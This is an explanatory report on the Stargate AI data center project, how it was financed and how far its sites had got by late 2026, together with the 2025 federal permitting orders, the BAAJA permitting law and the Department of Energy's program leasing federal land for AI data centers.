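Trump didn't take up the subject. He asked Altman to say more about medical research, and he himself talked mostly about investment and competition. He said, without giving any evidence, that the money "normally would have gone to China or other countries". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's lobbying for American campuses since September 2024, or with the first campus already being under construction in Texas.

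### What existed before the announcement

All three executives credited Trump with making the project possible. "We wouldn't have decided unless you won," Son told him. Ellison said that without Trump it would "simply be impossible". He also said that ten buildings were already under construction in Abilene, Texas.

Work there had begun about five months before the election. Satellite images and company records indicate that land clearing started at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The data center startup Crusoe began building a facility for Oracle in June, with $3.4 billion from the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle planned to spend about $7 billion on chips for the site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI emerges as sole customer for proposed Stargate AI infrastructure project*. The 200 MW substation that could power the first two buildings dated from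 2022.

Some of the money may not have been new either. At Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate in December 2024, Son had promised to invest $100 billion in the US. Trump told reporters that Stargate came on top of that pledge, but Bloomberg expected it to draw on the same money, in a story that Data Center Knowledge ran as *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025). Bloomberg also noted that in his first term Trump had repeatedly promoted corporate promises that came to nothing, such as Foxconn's aborted factory campus in Wisconsin, or that repackaged earlier plans. According to Futurism, one person told the Financial Times that Stargate's details weren't worked out and that people wanted to do "splashy things" in Trump's first week.

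By September 2025, OpenAI executives were using "Stargate" for almost everything the company did with chips and data centers except its work with Microsoft, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). This included projects that began months before the announcement, so the gigawatts and dollars now attributed to Stargate can't measure what the White House event added.

### Whether the money was there

A few hours after the event, Elon Musk wrote on X, "They don't actually have the money," and added that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know." Musk had a stake in the dispute, since he ran a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI. He was also working for Trump at the time to cut government costs. When Fox News asked about his comments, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Americans should "take President Trump's and those CEOs' word for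 it".

The published figures partly supported both sides. SoftBank had about $25 billion in cash at the end of September 2024, far less than $100 billion. But it also owned around 90% of Arm, a stake worth roughly $144 billion, which it could sell or borrow against.

The Financial Times reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each start with about $15 billion. The Information, a technology news site, put it at $19 billion each for 40% stakes, according to Business Reporter's *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19 billion to Stargate AI data center*. If the other investors paid at the same rate, the total equity would be:

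$19 billion ÷ 0.4 = $47.5 billion

That is less than half of the first $100 billion and less than a tenth of the $500 billion. The partners planned to cover the rest with loans and more equity. Borrowing on this scale is common for data centers (Meta arranged $29 billion of financing for its site in Louisiana), but lenders have to believe the borrower can repay.

In OpenAI's case they didn't. By February 2026 the joint venture had hired no staff and was developing no data centers, The Information found, as summarized in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The three partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders turned it down because of its heavy losses and unproven business model. It went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each:

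- **Oracle** agreed in July 2025 to develop 4.5 GW at several US sites. The two companies share the cost of overruns and delays, and they share any savings.
- **SoftBank's** energy subsidiary, SB Energy, develops and owns the campus in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI signs a long lease and controls the design.

In practice, Stargate is a brand for a set of contracts, and OpenAI is mostly a tenant or cloud customer. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said the company works through partners to protect its balance sheet. The partners borrow instead. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) cites a Financial Times analysis which found that companies supplying OpenAI with data centers, chips and computing had taken on about $96 billion of debt by November 2025. If OpenAI can't pay its bills, these companies and their lenders take the first losses.

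Chips are the hardest part of a data center to finance. Land, buildings and standard equipment make up only about $15 billion of a new data center's roughly $50 billion value, the Cyprus Mail reported, and nobody knows how long the chips will keep their value. In September 2025 Nvidia offered to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would have let OpenAI pay for chips over time and made other lenders more confident. The deal won't go ahead as the companies first described it, according to The Decoder.

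Musk was therefore wrong to suggest that the project couldn't get started, but right that most of the money wasn't in place. The claim that $100 billion would be deployed "immediately" has proved the least accurate. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of everything running at Abilene at $7.8 billion at the end of 2025 and $31.2 billion in November 2026. Work at the other sites adds to this, but most broke ground only in the second half of 2025 or later.

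### Sites and gigawatts by December 2026

In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW. OpenAI said it was on course to secure $500 billion and 10 GW of commitments by the end of that year, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). OpenAI missed the 10 GW goal with Oracle and SoftBank, and also bought computing capacity from Amazon, Google and others.

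Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey, counted seven US sites with over 9 GW of capacity planned by 2029. The capacities below come from that survey and include power for cooling and other equipment as well as the computers.

| Site | Planned capacity | Main power source | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 10, 2026; probably all eight running by November 1 |
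| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Construction well under way in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown | Frame and roof of the first building up in March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Foundation work in March 2026 |
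| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | Some cleared land in February 2026 |

Counting only the computers' own power, Abilene grew from 103 MW in September 2025 to 206 MW in December and 412 MW in May 2026. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered 618 MW. Epoch AI's figure of 824 MW for November 1 is less certain, because Epoch assumed the last two buildings took as long to finish as an earlier one. With cooling and other equipment included, 618 MW corresponds to about 0.9 GW and 824 MW to 1.2 GW.

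So about 1 GW was running after nearly half of the four years. The other six sites, none of which was operating in April, were planned to add a little over 8 GW. Epoch AI expects five of them to finish in the last quarter of 2028, just before Trump's term ends, which leaves almost no room for delay. It gives no date for the sixth, Lordstown.

OpenAI has already dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900 MW site. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that in September 2026 OpenAI was looking for data centers of just 20 to 30 MW to use while its gigawatt projects ran behind schedule. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, OpenAI's data center chief left around the start of September, and in October the company put Uday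 Ruddarraju, formerly head of infrastructure at Musk's xAI, in charge of computing and data centers.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for 2027 after candidates who favor restricting data centers won races in the November elections. The company also made new commitments on energy, water and infrastructure costs.

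### What the government contributed

At the event, Trump said he would "help a lot through emergency declarations," having declared a national energy emergency the day before. He also said he would make it easy for the companies to generate electricity at their own sites. When a reporter asked whether he would rescind Biden's order on federal land, he answered, "No, I wouldn't do that." He revoked it six months later.

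The offer on power sounds the most useful, since at least three of the seven sites rely on their own gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection, but those plants need state permits. Texas gave the deciding approval for the Shackelford County campus on November 19, 2026, after a two-month pause in permits for data center gas plants. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview Newsletter that it allows 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW. An earlier permit, for 709 MW, would have met less than half of the campus's needs. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during her campaign to pause all data center permits until the state has new safeguards. Local governments can also block data centers, and Lordstown has banned any more of them.

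A president's endorsement can still help a company. After the announcement, OpenAI held hundreds of meetings with firms that could offer land, power and other resources, and one executive described "a flood of people". Agencies also learned that the president wanted these projects to succeed. That may have made officials more helpful, although nobody has shown that it sped up a particular Stargate permit.

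Trump's endorsement did not persuade the lenders who later turned OpenAI down. It put no public money at risk, unlike the government "backstops" the company had asked for in November 2024, so it gave lenders no protection if OpenAI defaulted.

The rest of the record also gives no sign that a company needed a White House launch to build at this scale. The two largest known AI data centers, ranked by the electrical power their computers draw, are not part of Stargate. They are Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW, and the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI.

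With the announcement, the federal government endorsed Stargate and promised to help. Any legal effect had to come from separate measures, such as emergency declarations and permitting orders, most of which other developers could also use. The government has a more direct role in OpenAI's 10 GW campus in Ohio because the campus is on Department of Energy land. OpenAI leased the campus from SB Energy in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

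## The July 2025 permitting order and what survived the change of administration

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025, replacing Biden's order, which had offered developers a few federal sites on strict terms. The new order requires much less of developers and offers faster federal permits to almost any large AI data center, on private or federal land, and to the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that support it. Trump signed it a few hours after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which covers many of the same topics.

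### The dominance goal and the Action Plan

The plan goes back to Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on January 23, 2025. Its stated goal is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It doesn't mention data centers, electricity or AGI.

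Trump told officials to undo anything done under Biden's 2023 order on AI safety that stood in the way of this goal. He also gave his advisers 180 days, until July 22, to write a plan for reaching it, which explains the timing of the Action Plan.

The plan has more than 90 recommendations, in chapters on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs. Its introduction promises to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape", in a passage quoted by the law firm Mitchell Williams. According to TechTarget, the plan says environmental permits and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure at the speed required.

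For electricity, the infrastructure chapter first recommends keeping important power plants from closing early, drawing on backup generators at peak times and using better technology to carry more power on existing lines. For new supply, it recommends quick grid connections for plants that can run on demand, and market rules that reward them. Its examples of promising new sources are advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion.

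The plan is not binding by itself. *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that Trump's order turned many of the plan's permitting recommendations into instructions to agencies. Neither the plan nor the order gave FERC express directions, but the Energy Secretary turned to FERC three months later.

### Which projects qualify

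The order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or the production of synthetic training data. This excludes ordinary cloud data centers of any size.

The order also covers what such a facility depends on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, transformers, chips and network equipment, and the factories that make them. For power, it lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources", but not wind or solar.

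A project qualifies for help if it adds more than 100 MW of load, has at least $500 million of committed investment, protects national security, or receives a designation from the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy. Any AI data center that fits the definition automatically passes the load test. The other tests matter for projects such as transformer factories, which may use little power.

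### A 500 MW campus in Indiana

Suppose a company wants to build a 500 MW AI campus on private farmland in Indiana and run its own gas turbines until the utility can connect the campus. The project qualifies under the order because of its size.

The company might first ask for federal money. Trump told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. The campus would cost about $28 billion at the $57 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI expected to spend on Stargate.

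Federal money can bring a private project under NEPA, but the law exempts aid if the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes too little control when the aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A loan of nearly $14 billion would therefore not trigger an environmental review by itself. Congress had set no such percentage when Trump signed the order, so a court could have rejected the presumption. A more basic problem for the company is that an executive order can't appropriate the $14 billion.

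Next, the builders find that their access road would fill part of a wetland. If federal law protects the wetland, they need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. An individual permit can take up to two years, but a "nationwide permit" is much quicker because the Corps has already approved that type of minor work. Trump gave the Army 180 days, until January 19, 2026, to review whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit.

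The wetlands permit is a federal decision, so it can also require a review under NEPA. Trump told agencies to list within ten days any categorical exclusions that could help, and to create new ones with the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. The federal permitting council could then publish a schedule for the campus and move it into FAST-41, which coordinates federal permits. There is little to coordinate here, though, because this campus needs only one federal permit.

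The turbines and backup generators need air permits from the state. The order affects these permits indirectly. In it, Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change its rules under the Clean Air Act and other laws to speed up permits on private as well as federal land, and states apply many of those rules.

The order sets no deadlines for the remaining steps, which will probably decide when the campus opens. The county has to rezone the farmland, and the city or state has to approve the water supply. The utility has to study the connection, order transformers and perhaps build a new line. A state commission has to approve the price of the electricity.

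The order would help the company more at a different site, though it would still need a source of power. If the company chose a polluted former factory, it could use the EPA guidance on reusing contaminated land that Trump also wanted within 180 days. On federal land, it could avoid most local zoning, and a single consultation under the Endangered Species Act could cover common construction work at such sites for ten years.

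### The two orders side by side

| | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Land leasing | Defense and Energy each find at least three sites, if possible, and hold a competition | Interior and Energy offer sites after consulting industry; Defense leases base land competitively when it sees fit; no minimum number |
| Permitting | Mainly faster permits for the chosen federal sites | Exclusions, published schedules and rule changes for qualifying projects on any land |
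| Clean power | Developers match their use hour by hour with new clean generation | No requirement; gas and coal equipment qualifies for help |
| Labor | Labor standards among 16 factors for choosing lease winners | No provision |
| Model security and evaluation | Security standards for model weights; cooperation with government testing | No provision on models |
| Who pays | Developers pay all costs | Developers, possibly with federal loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements |
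| Deadlines | Targets of permits by the end of 2025 and full operation by the end of 2027 | Up to 180 days for agencies' own tasks; no opening date for any data center |
| Stated purpose | National security and leadership over competitors, with clean power | A further lead in technologies "essential to national security, economic prosperity, and scientific leadership" |

### Why so much of the policy survived

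Trump started undoing Biden's AI safety policy in his first week but left Biden's data center order in place for six months, then kept its main idea. The two presidents disagreed about almost everything in energy policy, so energy politics can't explain why both wanted data centers built.

Rivalry with China might explain what survived the change of administration, since both orders are about staying ahead. CIO Dive reported that at the signing, Trump said America had started the AI race and would win it, and his AI adviser David Sacks spoke of a "global competition". The preamble to the Action Plan calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, as quoted in Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan*.

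The other explanation is that both presidents gave the AI industry what it wanted. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the July initiative as "driven by tech leaders" who had called for faster permits. The changes between the two orders support this. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked for tax credits, loans and federal purchase commitments, and Trump's order includes all three kinds of help. The conditions he dropped would have delayed developers or raised their costs. However, Trump already disliked climate and labor rules and might have dropped them without lobbying.

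Model security is a better test of whether competition with China motivated the order. A president worried mainly about China should want to stop it from stealing American models, and Biden's lease terms were partly meant to do that. Anthropic and the Institute for Progress both wanted the government to protect models from theft. Trump's order has no such condition, which fits industry demand or a general dislike of regulation better than it fits concern about China. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a separate chapter of the Action Plan recommends working with AI developers on security.

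The industry wanted whatever power it could get soonest, so its demand doesn't explain either president's energy rules. Biden's terms ruled out ordinary gas plants. *Trump to Sign Bill That Could Curb His Attacks* (Plumer and Halper, 2026) reports that Trump's officials delayed approvals for hundreds of wind and solar projects. Both presidents were willing to slow some of the power supply to get the kind of energy they preferred. Someone who thought the country's future depended on having enough power by 2028 would presumably have accepted both gas and solar.

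The July order sets no opening date, which also counts against the idea that it was based on AGI timelines. Biden's order at least had a date that fitted forecasts of AGI. Individual officials may still have expected AGI soon. The simplest reading of the two orders is that both administrations saw a large domestic AI industry as the way to stay ahead of China, and listened to that industry about what it needed.

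### What agencies had done by late 2026

The Departments of Energy and Defense began offering land within months. The EPA concentrated on air pollution, as Harder (2026), in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*, reported that September:

- In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA created an exclusion for portable turbines that would apply if it later adopted separate standards for them as mobile equipment.
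- In May it proposed letting developers do more construction before they have an air permit.
- It also proposed ending the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for smaller pollution sources. States and local regulators would decide how much to consult.
- In the summer it issued guidance that power plants with no grid connection are generally outside the Acid Rain Program, which restricts sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

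The guidance exempts data centers' power plants from the program only if they are off the grid, a narrower exemption than *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026) described. The Indiana campus could use the exemption only while its turbines stayed unconnected to the grid.

The EPA may go further and treat some temporary turbines as mobile equipment. John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Harder that senior people at the agency had described a "hasty" proposal to do so. When asked about the proposal, the EPA pointed to its January rule. The agency says its changes speed up development without weakening environmental protection. Michael Gerrard, who founded Columbia University's center for climate change law, called Trump's approach "a wholesale bypass of environmental law".

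Opponents can't easily challenge the executive order itself, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court and mostly tells agencies to prepare things. They have a better chance once an agency issues a rule, permit or lease. So far, the disputes that Harder describes are about air permits for particular data centers. xAI faces a lawsuit over the temporary turbines at its sites near the Tennessee-Mississippi border. The case depends partly on whether the turbines count as mobile equipment, and the EPA's possible rule could help xAI on that point.

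In July 2026, three groups gave notice that they intended to sue over a Texas data center project. Its power supplier, VoltaGrid, has a permit to emit 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the 50 tons at which tougher controls and public review would apply. The groups allege that companies are dividing or limiting projects to stay below such thresholds. The EPA's proposal would also remove the federal guarantee of public participation for permits like this one.

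### Congress rewrites the permitting laws

Trump could tell agencies to apply the permitting laws differently, but only Congress could change the laws themselves. On December 3, 2026, he signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate had passed it by 62 votes to 33 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*) and the House by 249 to 176 (Plumer and Diaz, 2026, *Congress Passes Sweeping Bill to Speed Up Pipelines, Power Lines and Mines*).

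The law limits the scope and length of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act and expands federal authority to approve large transmission lines (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026). It also changes reviews under the Endangered Species Act. It gives opponents less time to sue on environmental grounds, allows fewer of them to sue, and reduces courts' power to stop construction (Altoona Mirror, *Trump signs energy permits bill*, 2026).

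The permitting law makes it easier to build the power lines and pipelines that data centers use, but it also contains provisions to make large data centers pay for grid upgrades. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both opponents' description of it as a law for data centers and some supporters' claim that it wouldn't help data centers at all. Congress may soon weaken the grid-upgrade provisions. On the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed an amendment that would exempt some data centers from them, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (2026) by Johnson, a critic of the law. The law could also make data centers on public land in Utah harder to stop, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026).

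Supporters argued that the law would help meet electricity demand, lower bills and win the AI race against China. At the signing, Trump said China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years while the United States had opened one.

Democrats insisted on provisions in the law that sharply limit the ability of presidents, including Trump, to cancel permits for approved projects and let developers seek damages from agencies that delay too long. Officials then signaled that they would let renewable projects proceed, according to Kimball (2026), in *Trump administration signals it will stop blocking renewable energy*. The administration had already approved 41 wind farms in November after delaying them at the Pentagon.

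### Were federal permits causing the delays?

Federal permitting mostly does not hold up the data centers themselves. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that developers put the vast majority of them on private land, where they need approval from state and local authorities. The Stargate campus in Abilene is a good counterexample to the Action Plan's "almost impossible" claim. Developers started it before either order existed and had most of it running by autumn 2026.

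Local opposition has stopped or slowed many others. The monitoring group Data Center Watch counted at least 106 data centers, worth about $198 billion, that developers delayed or abandoned amid community opposition in the first half of 2026. The count is limited as evidence about causes because it combines short delays with cancellations, and some of the projects may also have been short of power or money. It also doesn't include a comparable figure for projects that federal permits held up.

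In Heatmap's polling, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, at least 17 of them total bans. New Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pauses or restrictions.

Federal permits matter more for the power supply. Federal review of a new transmission line could take years, and experts expect BAAJA to speed up the lines that data centers need. Federal approval was also an obstacle for wind and solar, partly because Trump's officials were withholding it. The July order did not address a separate problem, the long wait for power plants to connect to the grid.

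So the order targeted a real but secondary cause of delay. Faster federal approvals could even worsen the main one. Liu and colleagues report that the new law might intensify the backlash, and that the EPA's looser pollution rules are already adding to it. BAAJA takes some powers from states, including some of their ability to challenge projects over water quality or hold up interstate transmission lines, but zoning stays local. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects developers to try to win towns over with visible benefits, such as paved roads, a new school or hospital improvements.

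## Department of Energy land offered for data centers

The Department of Energy owns large areas of land around its laboratories and former nuclear weapons plants. Since April 2025 it has been trying to lease some of this land to AI data center developers. It wanted construction to start by the end of 2025 and the first data centers to be running by the end of 2027. By early December 2026 it had developers for three sites, with combined plans for 12.8 GW. None of these data centers was running, and much of the largest campus may be built on private farmland.

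### Sixteen sites, then four

The department announced the program on April 3, 2025, in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). Eleven of the 16 sites were laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Idaho, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, Sandia, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Two were closed uranium enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. The other three were nuclear weapons sites: Savannah River in South Carolina, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri.

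Trump had already backed the idea in January. "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," he said, as quoted in Newsday.

On July 24 the department chose Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River as the first sites. In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, it said it would invite proposals in the coming months and might pick partners by the end of the year. Under the original plan, construction would have started by then. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the four sites could hold power plants as well as data centers, and called the program a step toward "the next Manhattan Project", according to the department.

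### How a company gets a lease

A company has to get through several stages, and the department's announcements often come at the second:

1. **Application.** The company proposes a data center and a way to power it. At Idaho, the department said it would judge proposals on the readiness of the technology, the company's finances and its plans for getting permits.
2. **Selection.** The department picks a company to negotiate with. The company has no right to the land yet.
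3. **Negotiation.** The two sides agree on terms for the whole life of the project, including who removes the buildings at the end.
4. **Approvals.** The project needs its permits, along with safety and security evaluations. Leasing federal land is also a federal decision, so NEPA applies. State regulators may have to approve the electricity contract.
5. **Award.** The department signs the lease, and the company can build.

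The company pays all costs, including decommissioning. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) wrote that the department expected the Idaho projects to be viable without direct government funding. Applicants could still discuss selling the department power or data services, or giving it some of their computing capacity.

### Portsmouth, Ohio

The biggest project is at the former enrichment plant near Piketon, a site the department passed over in July 2025. SB Energy, SoftBank's energy subsidiary, planned a 10 GW campus there. The Trump administration announced the project in February 2026 as part of a trade deal with Japan, and senior officials joined the company for a groundbreaking ceremony in March.

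Two months later, SB Energy applied to Ohio's environmental agency for a permit to build a 10 GW complex on about 1,016 acres of nearby private land, mostly farmland. The company told the local public broadcaster WOUB that it would build a combined total of 10 GW across the federal and private land, rather than 10 GW on each, as Forster (2026) reported in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*.

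SB Energy had not settled how much of the campus would go on federal land and how much on private land, though Forster thought perhaps most of it would be on private land. The latest evidence is a draft agreement that Pike County (2026) published for comment on November 18, which covers up to 17 data center buildings on "several thousand acres" at and around the federal site. The campus is therefore probably larger than the 1,016 acres in the permit application, but nobody has published how much of it would be on federal land. The full 10 GW can't yet be credited to the federal land program.

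OpenAI announced on August 17 that it will lease about 8 GW of the 10 GW for 20 years. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028 and will run mainly on power from the existing grid, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). For the rest, SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on more than 9 GW of gas plants and over $4 billion on transmission lines. OpenAI expects construction to last until 2032.

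OpenAI's lease is with SB Energy, which will own the data centers. SB Energy needs a separate lease from the Department of Energy for any buildings on the federal site. In late August, after OpenAI's announcement, a department spokesman said the agency was still working to complete and sign leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.

Nvidia, OpenAI's chip supplier, is taking on some of the financial risk by guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW. Deutscher reports that it has also agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops out and nobody replaces it. If SB Energy then had to sell the site for less than it was worth, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion of the difference. OpenAI once wanted a similar backstop from the federal government.

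The government's influence over the project comes partly from the power supply. Smith (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get the electricity, which the government controls under the trade deal. The land alone would not give Lutnick that influence, since SB Energy has options to buy the farmland next door.

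After the March ceremony, SB Energy told the state that it planned to start building in October. On October 15, Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, was in Cincinnati promoting what could be the world's largest data center (Steffen 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). A month later, Pike County wrote that it still expected construction to begin in 2026.

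### Paducah, Kentucky

The department asked for offers to develop its Paducah site in November 2025 and announced its choice on July 29, 2026. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and run a 1.8 GW campus, and the power company NextEra Energy will build 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries at or near the campus. The partners expect to invest more than $100 billion and finish in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). That is about $56 billion per gigawatt of campus capacity, close to what OpenAI expected to pay per gigawatt for Stargate.

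The department says the project will have electricity to spare for the regional grid, in line with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. This is true at times, but the surplus may be small. With the campus at full load and every gas plant running, only 0.2 GW would be left over. The batteries can release power at 2.6 GW, but they have to be charged first. Using only that 0.2 GW, they would need 13 hours of charging for each hour at full output, even without losses. They could help much more if they charged from the grid at night or when the campus was using less than its maximum.

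Kentucky's Public Service Commission still has to approve the power contract, even though the campus is on federal land.

### Savannah River, South Carolina

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's branch that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, ran the competition at Savannah River. It asked for proposals on September 30, 2025 (NNSA, 2025). It offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*.

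On July 20, 2026, it chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. Amentum proposes a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of its own power plants, gas-fired at first and nuclear later, because reactors take much longer to build. NNSA (2026) gave no opening date or split between gas and nuclear, and warned that selection "does not constitute a final lease award", so the project may not go ahead.

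The extra gigawatt might go to the grid, provide backup, or reflect reactors replacing the gas plants. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes all 2 GW as dedicated on-site generation, but NNSA also wants the project to make more power available to the grid.

### Oak Ridge and Idaho

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department held a briefing for companies in October 2025 and asked for proposals on October 27. It received some before the December 1 deadline but turned them down, at least for now, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. Spokesman Ben Williams said the department would concentrate on the leases in Ohio and Kentucky and had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later. He gave no other reason.

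The land itself may have counted against Oak Ridge. The department had offered two tracts there, of 95 and 150 acres, and 83 acres of the larger one belong to a national historical park on the site of a wartime uranium plant. It offered more than 12 times as much land at Savannah River. A developer planning a gigawatt campus with its own gas plants would probably prefer the larger site, though nobody at the department has said that this affected the decision.

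The Department of Energy offered about 44,000 acres in Idaho for data centers on September 8, 2025, in its first request for proposals under Trump. A month earlier, Boise State Public Radio's *Federal land is being used to 'power the global AI race'* (2025) had reported that the region could play a key role. According to Exchange Monitor, the land includes a tract that the reactor company NuScale studied for a nuclear plant before canceling the project in 2023.

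The department planned to choose developers for its Idaho site by December 19, 2025. Almost a year later, it has not announced any or explained the delay, although companies can still apply. One possible reason is that it gave priority to applicants with new kinds of energy, such as advanced reactors, enhanced geothermal systems and underground cold storage (*Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). By contrast, the two projects closest to construction, Portsmouth and Paducah, both rely on gas.

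### The rest of the list, and military bases

Los Alamos and Sandia, the two nuclear weapons laboratories in New Mexico, were on the list of 16 sites, but there is no public sign of a competition for private data centers at either. Los Alamos is getting two government supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which NNSA will use for its own work (NNSA, 2026). Argonne, near Chicago, has come closer to the original idea of putting private data centers on department land. In July 2026 it asked companies for advice on a 100,000-GPU center to be financed largely by private investors (Smith, 2026).

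Military bases are a separate program. The Air Force runs its own competition and signs its own leases.

### How far the program has slipped

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy; OpenAI is the main tenant | 10 GW, partly on private land | Construction due to begin in 2026; first 800 MW in 2028, the rest by 2032 |
| Paducah | Brookfield | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen; completion expected in 2031 |
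| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | Negotiating a lease; no opening date |
| Idaho | None announced | Not known | Still open to applications |
| Oak Ridge | None | None | Proposals turned down for now |

If SB Energy starts construction before the end of 2026, the program will have missed its target for that step by about a year. It will also miss its target for opening. The first 800 MW at Portsmouth is due in 2028. That is about 6% of the 12.8 GW planned, and those buildings may not be on federal land. Paducah's completion date is four years after the original target for opening, although part of the campus could open sooner.

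Environmental reviews, which both presidents tried to shorten, don't explain most of the delay so far. The department took five months to go from its first request for information to its first request for proposals. It then took eight to ten months to choose developers at Paducah and Savannah River, though Biden's schedule had allowed three months for that step. Reviews and permits may cause more delay now that there are projects to review.

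Private developers lost less time before construction. At Abilene, they had most of the campus running a little over two years after they began clearing the land. If SB Energy starts in late 2026 and opens its first buildings in 2028, it will build at a similar pace, but its project will have first gone through more than a year of preparation at the Department of Energy.

Officials cited the AI race, jobs and cheaper energy as reasons for the program. They did not mention AGI when they announced the competition at Idaho or the winners at Savannah River and Paducah. Wright said the Paducah campus would help ensure that "the United States wins the AI race". A completion date of 2031 is more consistent with a long race than with a forecast of AGI by 2028.

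### Local opposition and the case for federal land

Developers who build on federal land avoid most local zoning but can still face local opposition. Developers proposed at least nine data centers in southeast Ohio in the year to June 2026, and residents worried about electricity, water, fumes from backup generators and the look of the countryside. In Tennessee, the two counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. The moratoriums don't apply to the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules, so they don't explain why the department turned down the proposals there.

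Cloud companies also want to know what a federal site offers them. Bryan Lopez of Microsoft's federal business told a nuclear weapons conference in January 2026 that NNSA should "state its value propositions" early (Rorie 2026, *Supporting host communities key to data center success, NDS told*).

The department's Paducah site, for example, has spare transmission capacity, water, fiber-optic cables and land, much of it left over from a plant that enriched uranium until 2013. People nearby are also used to heavy industry. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said local and state officials strongly supported the project.

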